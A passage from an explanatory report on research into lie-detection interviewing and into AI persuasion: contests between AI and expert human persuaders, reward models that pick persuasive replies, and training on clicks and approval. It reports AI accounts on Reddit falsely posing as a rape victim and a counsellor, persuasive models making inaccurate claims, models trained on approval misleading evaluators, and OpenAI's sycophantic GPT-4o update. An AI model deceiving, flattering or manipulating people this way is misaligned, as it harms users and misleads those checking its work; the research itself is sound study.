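3. The interviewer asks specific questions that cover the innocent explanations, such as "Did you go near the office after six?" and "Has anyone else used your card this week?", still without mentioning the log.
4. Only then does the interviewer reveal the log and ask the employee to explain it.

An innocent employee will probably have mentioned the folder or the borrowed card by the third step. A guilty one who has said no to both questions now has to contradict either the log or those answers. The contradiction is in the interview record, so the interviewer no longer needs to interpret a nervous glance.

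In 2006, Hartwig and colleagues tested the method with 82 Swedish police trainees, each of whom interviewed one mock suspect about a staged theft. Half the suspects were guilty. Trainees who had learned the method judged 85% of their suspects correctly, while the others judged 56% correctly. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 41 trainees. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 48 percentage points, but even 11 points is well above the typical gain from teaching people to watch for signs of lying. Timothy Luke and colleagues (2016) also found that training in the method made American law enforcement officers more accurate.

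The method needs evidence that the suspect doesn't know about, which interviewers often lack. It also depends on guilty suspects denying or avoiding what the interviewer already knows. A suspect who expects hidden evidence could admit to everything except the crime. Honest people can also contradict a record because they have forgotten something. An experienced criminal may have had weeks and a lawyer's advice to prepare a story, compared with minutes for a student in a mock theft.

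### Questions that expose a lie

Good questions can help interviewers detect lies even without evidence gathered beforehand. Timothy Levine and colleagues (2014) had students play a trivia game with a partner for a prize and gave them a chance to cheat. An expert interviewer then questioned each student about cheating and judged all 33 correctly. In a second experiment, five other experts conducted 89 interviews and were right about cheating in 97.8% of them.

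The researchers then showed recordings of the interviews to students, who judged 79% of them correctly in the first experiment and 94% in the second, compared with the usual 54%. The students had no special skill at judging lies, so the experts must have drawn out answers that made the truth fairly obvious, which in the lens model means they had raised the validity of the cues.

In ten comparisons that Bond and DePaulo collected, people who interacted with the speaker were not significantly better at telling lies from truths than people who only watched. Questioning a suspect helps only if liars and honest people answer the questions differently, and most people may not know which questions do that.

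Levine and colleagues' results probably overstate how well the same experts would do with a murder suspect. The interviewers knew exactly what kind of cheating was possible and when it could have happened, and a student who cheated at trivia has much less to lose by confessing than someone who faces prison. The experiments also compared expert interviewers with students who watched rather than asked the questions, so they can't show how much of the experts' success came from experience and how much a novice could have achieved with a good list of questions.

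## Experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders

Research on persuasion compares experts with novices more directly than the interviewing experiments did. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues gave ordinary people, champion debaters, professional fundraisers and AI systems the same task and measured their results in the same way. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

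In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. The researchers used six commercial AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and instructed them to persuade mainly by supplying information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

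The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. One group consisted of 87 laypeople selected through a tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations over three weeks. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters voted on which issues everyone would argue about, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 plus a bonus that depended on how their persuasiveness compared with the AI systems'. The 19 canvassers came from a fundraising firm and earned £140 an hour.

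| Persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Each lead has a margin of error of about ±1.5 pp. AI was ahead on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal, perhaps because their views could move further toward agreement.

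The canvassers had a median of about 10,000 career conversations, but they did only about 2 percentage points better than random laypeople and no better than the amateurs from the tournament. This resembles the record of experienced therapists, but it isn't a clean measure of what the canvassers had learned from their work, because in the experiment they typed, and they sought support for policies instead of money.

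### Coaching the debaters

Until the second experiment, the researchers had given these persuaders no measure of how persuasive they were, though tournament players knew whether they had reached the next round. Then 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It showed them transcripts of their earlier conversations, marked with how far each participant's opinion had moved. At any point in a transcript, they could see what the AI would have written in their place. They could also read the AI's instructions and argue with the AI. Afterwards they tried again to persuade people on the same issues.

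This is far better feedback than persuaders normally get, because it showed them how the listener's opinion had changed and what a stronger persuader would have said instead. After receiving it, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could easily be due to chance. AI still beat them by 4.1 percentage points.

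Eight hours is a short time to change habits formed over nine years of competition. The marked transcripts were also less informative than they look, because each debater had held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. If participants' opinions move up or down by about 20 points for reasons unrelated to the persuader, a debater who compared nine conversations using one approach with nine using another would face a standard error of about 9 points, which is more than a debater's average effect. The AI's alternative replies don't have this problem, but someone who sees a good 300-word reply full of statistics may still be unable to produce one.

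The experiment had no group of debaters who returned without coaching, so even the gain of 1.0 pp might have come from extra practice. The results do make it unlikely that this kind of coaching produces a gain of much more than 2.5 pp, but they don't show what a year of coaching would do.

### How much persuaders differ

Group averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. The 43 coached debaters have two estimates each, from before and after coaching, which makes 318 in all. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 pp, compared with 13.9 pp for AI in the same experiments. These estimates allow for luck by pulling each person's result towards the group average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 results were significantly better than the AI's, fewer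 than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.

The standard deviation of true skill between persuaders, pooled across groups, was only about 0.7 percentage points. Someone better than five-sixths of their group would therefore move opinion by less than one point more than the group's average. But persuaders averaged about eight to 25 conversations each, depending on the group, which is few for measuring such small differences.

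The tournament suggests that the spread might be somewhat larger. In a bell curve, the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so with a spread of 0.7 pp, winners chosen without error would beat the average layperson by 1.2 pp. The actual winners beat random laypeople by 2.5 pp. Either laypeople differ more than the pooled figure implies, or the winners benefited from their practice, their higher pay and the four days they had to prepare. Even so, copying the best human persuaders would close only a small part of the gap between a learner's results and the AI's.

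### Speed, length and facts

In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply averaging 54 words. The AI systems sent 294 words in less than a second. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers included AI systems in the second experiment whose replies were about as slow and as short as a debater's. Software delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. Length was harder to control because the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the target every day to bring the running average back to 54 words. If the first 40% of the sample had averaged 60 words a message, for example, the target for the rest would have been (54 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 50 words.

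Under these restrictions, AI tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Unrestricted AI did 4.2 points better than the restricted version, so its lead over the best humans seems to depend on writing more, and faster, than a person can.

An AI system that writes at human speed would probably still persuade better than most people, although no experiment compared the two directly. The restricted AI matched the coached debaters, whose effect of 9.7 pp was 5 pp larger than that of random laypeople.

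Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text works because it contains more facts. Unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and restricted AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, claim density on a logarithmic scale explained 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The restrictions also lowered participants' ratings of argument strength and of their own learning, each by about 12 points. Ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points.

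These results don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. Nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make more or fewer claims, and the restricted AI also differed from the unrestricted one in speed and length. The debaters' results allow a rough check, using a logarithmic scale on which multiplying the number of claims by a given factor always adds the same amount to the effect. The drop from 37 claims to 12 accompanied a loss of 4.2 pp, which gives a slope of 4.2/ln(37/12) ≈ 3.7. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, so the debaters must have gone from about 3.0 claims to 4.6.

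| Comparison | Lead predicted from claims | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters after coaching (4.6 claims) over debaters before (3.0) | 3.7 × ln(4.6/3.0) ≈ 1.6 pp | 1.0 pp |
| Restricted AI (12 claims) over coached debaters (4.6) | 3.7 × ln(12/4.6) ≈ 3.6 pp | 0.0 pp |

The first prediction fits well, but the second is outside the confidence interval. At human speed, the debaters used fewer than half as many claims as AI but persuaded people just as well. They either chose better claims or did something useful that a count of claims doesn't measure. The researchers' own analysis also suggests this. After they adjusted for the number of claims, humans were 1.4 percentage points ahead of AI, just short of statistical significance.

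Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This distinction is hard to apply to a conversation with 37 factual claims in 14 minutes, because few listeners could check the claims as they heard them.

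### Raising money

The fourth experiment was closer to the canvassers' normal work. Eighteen canvassers from the firm AppcoUK competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had collected £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed the AI to explain what individual donations achieve. After about ten minutes of conversation, participants decided how much of their £1 bonus to give.

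Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence has a confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Slightly more people gave something after talking to the AI, but most of the difference came from larger gifts.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real donations. People may treat an unexpected pound as the researchers' money, and a fundraiser who asks for £10 a month has to overcome worries about the household budget that don't arise in the experiment. But politeness is a less likely explanation for the gifts than for the opinion ratings.

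### Is this interpersonal skill?

Typing five times as much as the other side can help win an argument, but it may not be the kind of skill that therapists and negotiators try to develop. The evidence is weak that the human persuaders were better at dealing with people and lost only because they knew fewer facts. In 71% of human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and AI beat them by 6.0 percentage points. In the donation experiment, participants rated AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. However, AI scored higher on every question, so a general feeling of having been convinced may have raised all its ratings.

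There is also little evidence that AI won by understanding its listeners better. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a 2025 experiment, provides some. Participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received facts about the participant's background. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. Adapting to the listener may therefore help AI, but the human opponents were not experts.

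The throughput test suggests that current AI systems are about as good as expert humans at choosing what to say in a written argument, and far better at recalling and writing facts quickly. A model can learn to recall and write facts quickly without feedback from listeners, which matters for any forecast based on how people learn.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again. The 2,782 respondents from the policy experiments had held their conversations five to ten months earlier.

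| | Immediately after (pp) | At follow-up (pp) | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained. Its lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 pp but was still statistically significant. People who had only pretended to agree out of politeness would have had no reason to keep pretending months later, so at least part of the change was probably real. A single follow-up can't show whether the rest disappeared within a week or faded over the whole period, which would matter to a campaign deciding when to contact voters.

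The effect on donations did not last. Among participants who received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither those who had talked to AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

The researchers had not planned the follow-up when they registered the experiments, and each conversation was a one-off. People who use a chatbot every day might hear the same case many times. Nobody has yet compared AI and human persuaders over repeated conversations on the same issue.

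### Repeated questions in a quiz

One earlier experiment did have people deal with the same persuader several times. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people for a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Each quiz taker's persuader, either a layperson who could earn a bonus or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

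| Assigned answer | Followed Claude | Followed a human | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| Wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 |

These percentages include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so they aren't persuasive effects in the sense used here. The effect on accuracy is easier to interpret. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Accuracy fell to 62% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55% when Claude did.

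Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about one point with each further question, while the human persuaders' performance stayed steady. The fall came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had recognised one of its false arguments followed its advice less often afterwards, but those who caught a human making one did not become more suspicious. Listeners can evidently learn too, at least when they know enough to recognise a bad argument. They may learn more slowly on political questions, where participants rarely noticed false claims.

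A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, though it was better at arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded people partly by sounding certain, using words such as "completely" and "totally". Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation on conversations from their own experiment and found that AI used fewer such words than humans did. In a quiz, a confident tone is often the only sign that a partner knows the answer, whereas in a policy debate people can judge the arguments. In both experiments, AI wrote about five times as much as the humans did.

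### Why a meta-analysis found no lead

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the top of that interval is about 2.3 percentage points, well below AI's leads over expert humans in the newer experiments.

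Most of the comparisons tested something different. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used models from the GPT-3 family. In seven, people read a single message instead of having a conversation. A person who writes one short message has time to look things up and polish the wording, and the AI cannot send five times as much text. Based on the throughput test, we would expect a near tie under those conditions.

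*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise attributes the newer results to frontier models in live conversation. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues can't confirm this. When they analysed model type, format and topic together, AI did much better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. But they were estimating five differences from 12 results, and the same analysis ranked GPT-3 models above GPT-4 ones, which suggests it was partly fitting noise. When they analysed format alone, the difference was small and not significant.

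### Speech and newer models

All the contests so far took place in writing. In speech, the AI's speed advantage should largely disappear, because it can't talk much faster than people can listen. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in Britain talked aloud, most of them to GPT-4o, about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The conversations lasted about ten minutes and contained about 1,300 words, or about 650 per side if both spoke equally. At six replies per conversation, Hackenburg's debaters typed about 320 words and the AI about 1,760, so speech would roughly double the human's word count and cut the AI's by more than half.

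Spoken AI can change opinions. When Frantzi and colleagues told a model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions moved in that direction by the equivalent of 9.6 percentage points on a 0–100 scale. The opposite instruction produced a shift of 3.8 points. They did not tell the model to persuade anyone. People found the model more persuasive when it was agreeable and flattering, but this behaviour was not associated with changes of opinion. This is weak evidence about flattery because the model flattered people in around nine out of ten conversations, leaving few others for comparison.

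That experiment had no human persuaders. Neither did the small audio group of 24 people in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) or a much larger experiment in which AI systems telephoned about 4,300 Americans to discuss defence spending or aid to the poor. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls*, reports that whether the caller sounded like a man or a woman made no meaningful difference. Without a human comparison, we don't know whether AI would beat a good canvasser on the telephone, let alone on a doorstep or by video. Human rapport may not be enough to offset any advantage AI has, because recent experiments with people found only a small gain from showing political messages on video instead of in text.

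Research on newer models also lacks a comparison with skilled human persuaders. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, with a fifth of the titles secretly marked as sponsored. When a chatbot tried to sell the sponsored titles, 61% of people chose one, compared with 22% of those who used a search engine that ranked sponsored titles near the top. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the study found no significant differences between them. With only about 80 people per model in each condition, it could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. It also had no human bookseller, so it shows that newer models can influence real choices but not how they compare with a skilled salesperson.

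### From paid chats to ordinary life

Participants in Hackenburg's experiments had agreed to a conversation and received about £12 an hour for it, whereas someone who gets an unexpected message from a campaign can ignore it. The persuaders were also strangers, and people may listen more to a friend or their own doctor than to a canvasser or an AI system. The chat slowed the human persuaders down because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. A fundraiser who works by text message could keep a file of good answers, which might narrow the gap between humans and AI, given what the throughput test found.

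Linch puts AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense that includes building relationships and influencing crowds. Linch's reason is that AI's visible influence seems much smaller than the experiments would suggest. Tadepalli argues that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world. This gap is a good reason not to treat 12.9 percentage points as the effect of an AI campaign. It is weaker evidence about AI's skill, because even a very persuasive system has little influence if few people talk to it about the subject, and a successful covert campaign would be hard to notice.

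In one unpaid public test, researchers in Zurich secretly had AI accounts post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. Some falsely claimed relevant experience, including one that posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. We can't tell how much of their success came from these false claims, which honest human users would not make. People who ask for counterarguments may also be easier to persuade than others.

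## Experiments that train AI on people's reactions

In the contests between AI and expert persuaders, the researchers told commercial models to be persuasive but did not train them further. If feedback helps machines as it helps people under good conditions, training on listeners' reactions should make models more persuasive. The largest test so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities had British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models between December 2024 and May 2025. Across three experiments, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

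### Choosing the best of several replies

The first experiment supplied the 56,283 conversations for the reward model introduced earlier. The researchers trained the model and put it to work in live conversations as follows:

1. They cut each conversation into overlapping pieces, consisting of the first exchange, the first two exchanges, and so on.
2. They trained GPT-4o to predict from each piece how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. To keep it from memorising quirks of the data, they also trained it to predict the person's next message, whether the person had given the latest message a thumbs-up, and how the person would rate the conversation.
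3. In the later experiments, whenever a participant sent a message, a language model wrote several candidate replies, 12 in the second experiment and 20 in the third.
4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Participants reported their new opinion only at the end, so a single conversation couldn't show which message had worked. Therapists face the same problem with patients' scores. But from tens of thousands of conversations, a reward model can learn which kinds of message tend to come before a large change in opinion.

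Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B are open models, which anyone can download and modify. Their persuasive effect was 7.3 pp without the reward model, and using it to choose replies added 2.3 pp, or about a third. According to the preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the smaller model's effect rose from about 6 pp to 9 pp, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. By comparison, eight hours of coaching added 1.0 pp to the debaters' effect, which could have been due to chance.

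Commercial models gained much less. On average, choosing replies added 0.6 pp to an effect of 9.8 pp. The models gained nothing in the second experiment and 0.8 pp in the third.

The researchers suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. A simple formula shows why this matters. If the true effects of the candidate replies follow a bell curve, the average gain from choosing one of *k* replies is

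gain = *m<sub>k</sub>* · *r* · *σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the replies' true effects, *r* is the correlation between the reward model's predictions and those effects, and *m<sub>k</sub>* is how many standard deviations the best of *k* random draws lies above the mean on average. The value of *m<sub>k</sub>* is 1.63 for 12 replies, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Halving the variety of the replies halves the gain, and even 100 candidates instead of 12 would not make up for it.

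The gain of 2.3 pp may not be entirely due to feedback. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o, and it chose among replies written by Llama, a weaker model. GPT-4o might have picked better replies than Llama's average even without having seen how anybody reacted. The experiment had no group in which an untrained GPT-4o chose the replies, so we can't separate the two contributions. Because the method uses a strong model to choose replies, anyone copying it needs access to one as well as to a small model.

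The method could probably be improved. Each conversation followed one assigned strategy, such as storytelling or supplying facts, and every candidate reply had to follow it. The researchers expect larger gains from a reward model that can also switch strategies. They trained on a single set of conversations, so their results don't show how much a set ten times as large would have helped.

We also don't know whether the extra persuasion lasts. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, but that measurement was taken before the reward model existed. The reward model was trained on opinions that people reported straight after the conversation, so its training did not favor arguments for staying convincing weeks later.

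### Why imitation added so little

The researchers also tried a simpler method, training the open models to imitate 9,270 successful conversations. They excluded the weakest models and predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from their initial opinion, demographics and other characteristics. They then kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion exceeded the prediction by the most. Imitation added only 0.26 pp, which was not statistically significant, and combining it with the reward model brought no special benefit.

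How the researchers chose the conversations may explain much of this. A large change of opinion can come from a good argument, but also from a participant who was easy to persuade or answered carelessly. Suppose that conversations differ in true persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 2 pp, and that opinions vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 20 pp. The top quarter of results would then exceed the average by about 25 pp, but only 0.25 pp of that would come from better conversations, so a model that copied them perfectly would gain only 0.25 pp. These standard deviations are invented, so the close match with the measured gain is partly luck, but any realistic figures would give a small gain.

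The reward model could learn despite the same noise because it was trained on failures as well as successes. If half of the 56,283 conversations used a certain kind of argument and half did not, the difference between their average results would have a standard error of only about 0.17 points. A model trained only on successful conversations can't make that comparison, so it learns to copy whatever they contain, including weak messages and any habits that were just as common in the failures.

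A later experiment seems to contradict this. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues. The texts came from GPT-4 or from Llama 3.1 8B at one of three stages of training, and a control group read neutral texts. The researchers had first trained the Llama model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused some requests to be persuasive, and then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which uses pairs of texts to make a model more likely to write like the better one and less likely to write like the worse one. They treated the argument that had changed a reader's opinion more as the better one.

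Imitation increased the change in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations, and preference optimisation added 0.03. With about 175 readers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of preference optimisation runs from about −0.18 to 0.24, so a useful gain remains possible.

The results may differ because the models had different training beforehand. The Llama models in the *Levers* study had already learned to hold ordinary conversations, and the conversations they imitated came from other AI systems given the same instructions. Dalmiere and colleagues started with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites, so imitation may mostly have taught it to argue normally again. Their preference pairs came from the same collection of arguments the model had imitated, which left less to learn. They also chose the training settings by whether another AI system judged the output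 coherent, rather than by whether the output persuaded people.

The experiment is harder to trust as a guide because GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than neutral ones, although Dalmiere and colleagues told it to be persuasive and gave it information about each reader. In the *Levers* study, by contrast, a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 percentage points. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not preregister their experiment, meaning they did not publish their analysis plan in advance.

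Other researchers have begun to reward models for changing beliefs, but not always people's beliefs. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), for example, simulated the person being persuaded.

### Larger models and personal information

Feedback is only one way to make a model more persuasive. The table compares the gains that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found from different changes.

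| Change | Gain (pp) | Persuasive effect without the change (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Reward model chooses replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Instruction to supply information, instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Reward model chooses replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
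| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Imitation of successful conversations, open models | 0.3 (not significant) | 7.3 |

The figure for computing power comes from a trend across 17 models, from one with half a billion parameters to the largest commercial models of spring 2025. Among open models that the researchers post-trained identically, the trend was similar, at 1.8 pp for each tenfold increase. Among models post-trained by their developers, it was only 0.3 pp, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 1.9. These models differ in post-training as well as size, and there were too few to separate the two effects, so the result doesn't show that size stops mattering in commercial models.

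The two versions of GPT-4o give a better idea of how much post-training can matter, because they were probably the same size. The newer one was 3.5 pp more persuasive. At 1.6 pp for each tenfold increase in computing power, achieving the same gain through scale would take about 160 times as much. OpenAI has not published enough detail to show which part of the new training was responsible, or whether the company was trying to make the model more persuasive.

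Using personal information about participants increased persuasion less than many people feared. The researchers put participants' opinions and reasons in the model's instructions, and also used such information to train the models and the reward model. In the later experiments, this information included age, education, party and political knowledge. The average gain was 0.43 pp (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 pp in any experiment. Bengio and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed, with some studies finding gains of about 3 pp.

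The small benefit from personalisation helps a developer that wants to learn from pooled feedback. An argument that works on one person tends to work on others, so the developer can learn from everyone's reactions together. If each listener needed a different argument, the developer could learn little about persuading one person from a million conversations with others.

Some techniques that human persuaders value did not help the models. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first asks about the other person's views and listens at length, worked less well than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, also worked less well. People may use such techniques better than these models do, but training a model to copy skilled canvassers could make it less persuasive.

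### The loss of accuracy

Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less truthful. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims counted as accurate.

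| Change | Change in persuasive effect (pp) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Imitation of successful conversations, open models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The instruction to supply information also lowered accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o followed it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

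To estimate how persuasive a model could become with every advantage at once, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasive effect. Their average effect was 15.9 pp (26.1 pp among participants who initially disagreed), compared with 9.4 pp across all conversations. The AI made an average of 22.5 fact-checkable claims in each of the 500, of which about seven (30%) were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 such claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

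The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever that would help, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. A model that states as many facts as it can probably runs out of ones it can state reliably and starts to make mistakes.

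If so, accuracy and persuasion need not conflict as much as the table suggests. The reward model was trained to predict changes of opinion, not to score false claims lower. A developer could check the candidate replies and discard inaccurate ones, though this would slow the conversation and perhaps reduce the number of claims. But a developer that cares only about persuasion has little reason to do this as long as listeners don't notice the errors.

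### Clicks as feedback

Asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation is expensive. Companies already have enormous amounts of cheaper feedback because they record what their customers click on. At Meta, Facebook's parent company, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used click data to train a model that rewrites advertisers' text (*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*).

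Many advertisers had already tested several texts with the same picture and audience. Jiang and colleagues paired these texts and trained a reward model to predict which of the two had attracted clicks from a larger share of viewers. They then used reinforcement learning to make a small Llama model write texts that the reward model scored highly. They had to penalise length because the model otherwise tended to make the texts too long.

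In a ten-week experiment in 2024, 34,849 American advertisers were randomly assigned to use either this model or one trained only to imitate good ads. The share of views that led to a click rose from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7%. The reported standard error implies a confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small. Advertisers with this model also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which may explain some of the gain, because Facebook's system had more versions to choose from when it looked for the one that worked best.

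This feedback is less noisy than the reactions in a conversation experiment, because thousands of people see each text. But Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear result. If 3% of viewers click on an ad and 2% of those who click buy something, 100,000 viewers produce 3,000 clicks and 60 purchases. A company that counted purchases instead of clicks would then need about 50 times as many viewers to detect the same relative difference between two ads.

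Jiang and colleagues analysed clicks, not purchases, so their results show that the model got better at attracting clicks but not that the advertisers sold more. A text that makes people curious may attract clicks without selling anything. They trained the model only once, on old data, and suggest that feeding back the results of its own ads could improve it further by letting it try styles that no advertiser had used.

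### Approval as feedback

A chatbot's users can also say directly whether they like an answer. A model trained on such feedback may learn to seem right instead of being right. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported this effect in 2024 in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. Training the model to win evaluators' approval did not make it better at either task, but people became more likely to accept its wrong answers, by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

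Researchers who later examined the code reported serious bugs that had made the training unrealistic. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence of the effect. The original figures are therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people, although the basic concern remains. Bengio and colleagues warn that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users, and that trying to train models to be truthful can instead reward falsehoods that are harder to detect.

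The best-known failure of training on approval occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses "sycophantic" to describe a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval. OpenAI says the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

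OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. A user describes a poor business plan, and the model can either point out its flaws or praise it.

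| Reply | Main reward | Expected user approval | Total if approval counts for 10% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaws | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Training favours the honest reply if approval counts for less than a third of the total and favours praise if it counts for more, even though the signals themselves are the same in both cases.

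OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. The update did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up clicks, as the training had, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it.

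OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within days, widespread use had exposed a problem that the company's tests had missed.

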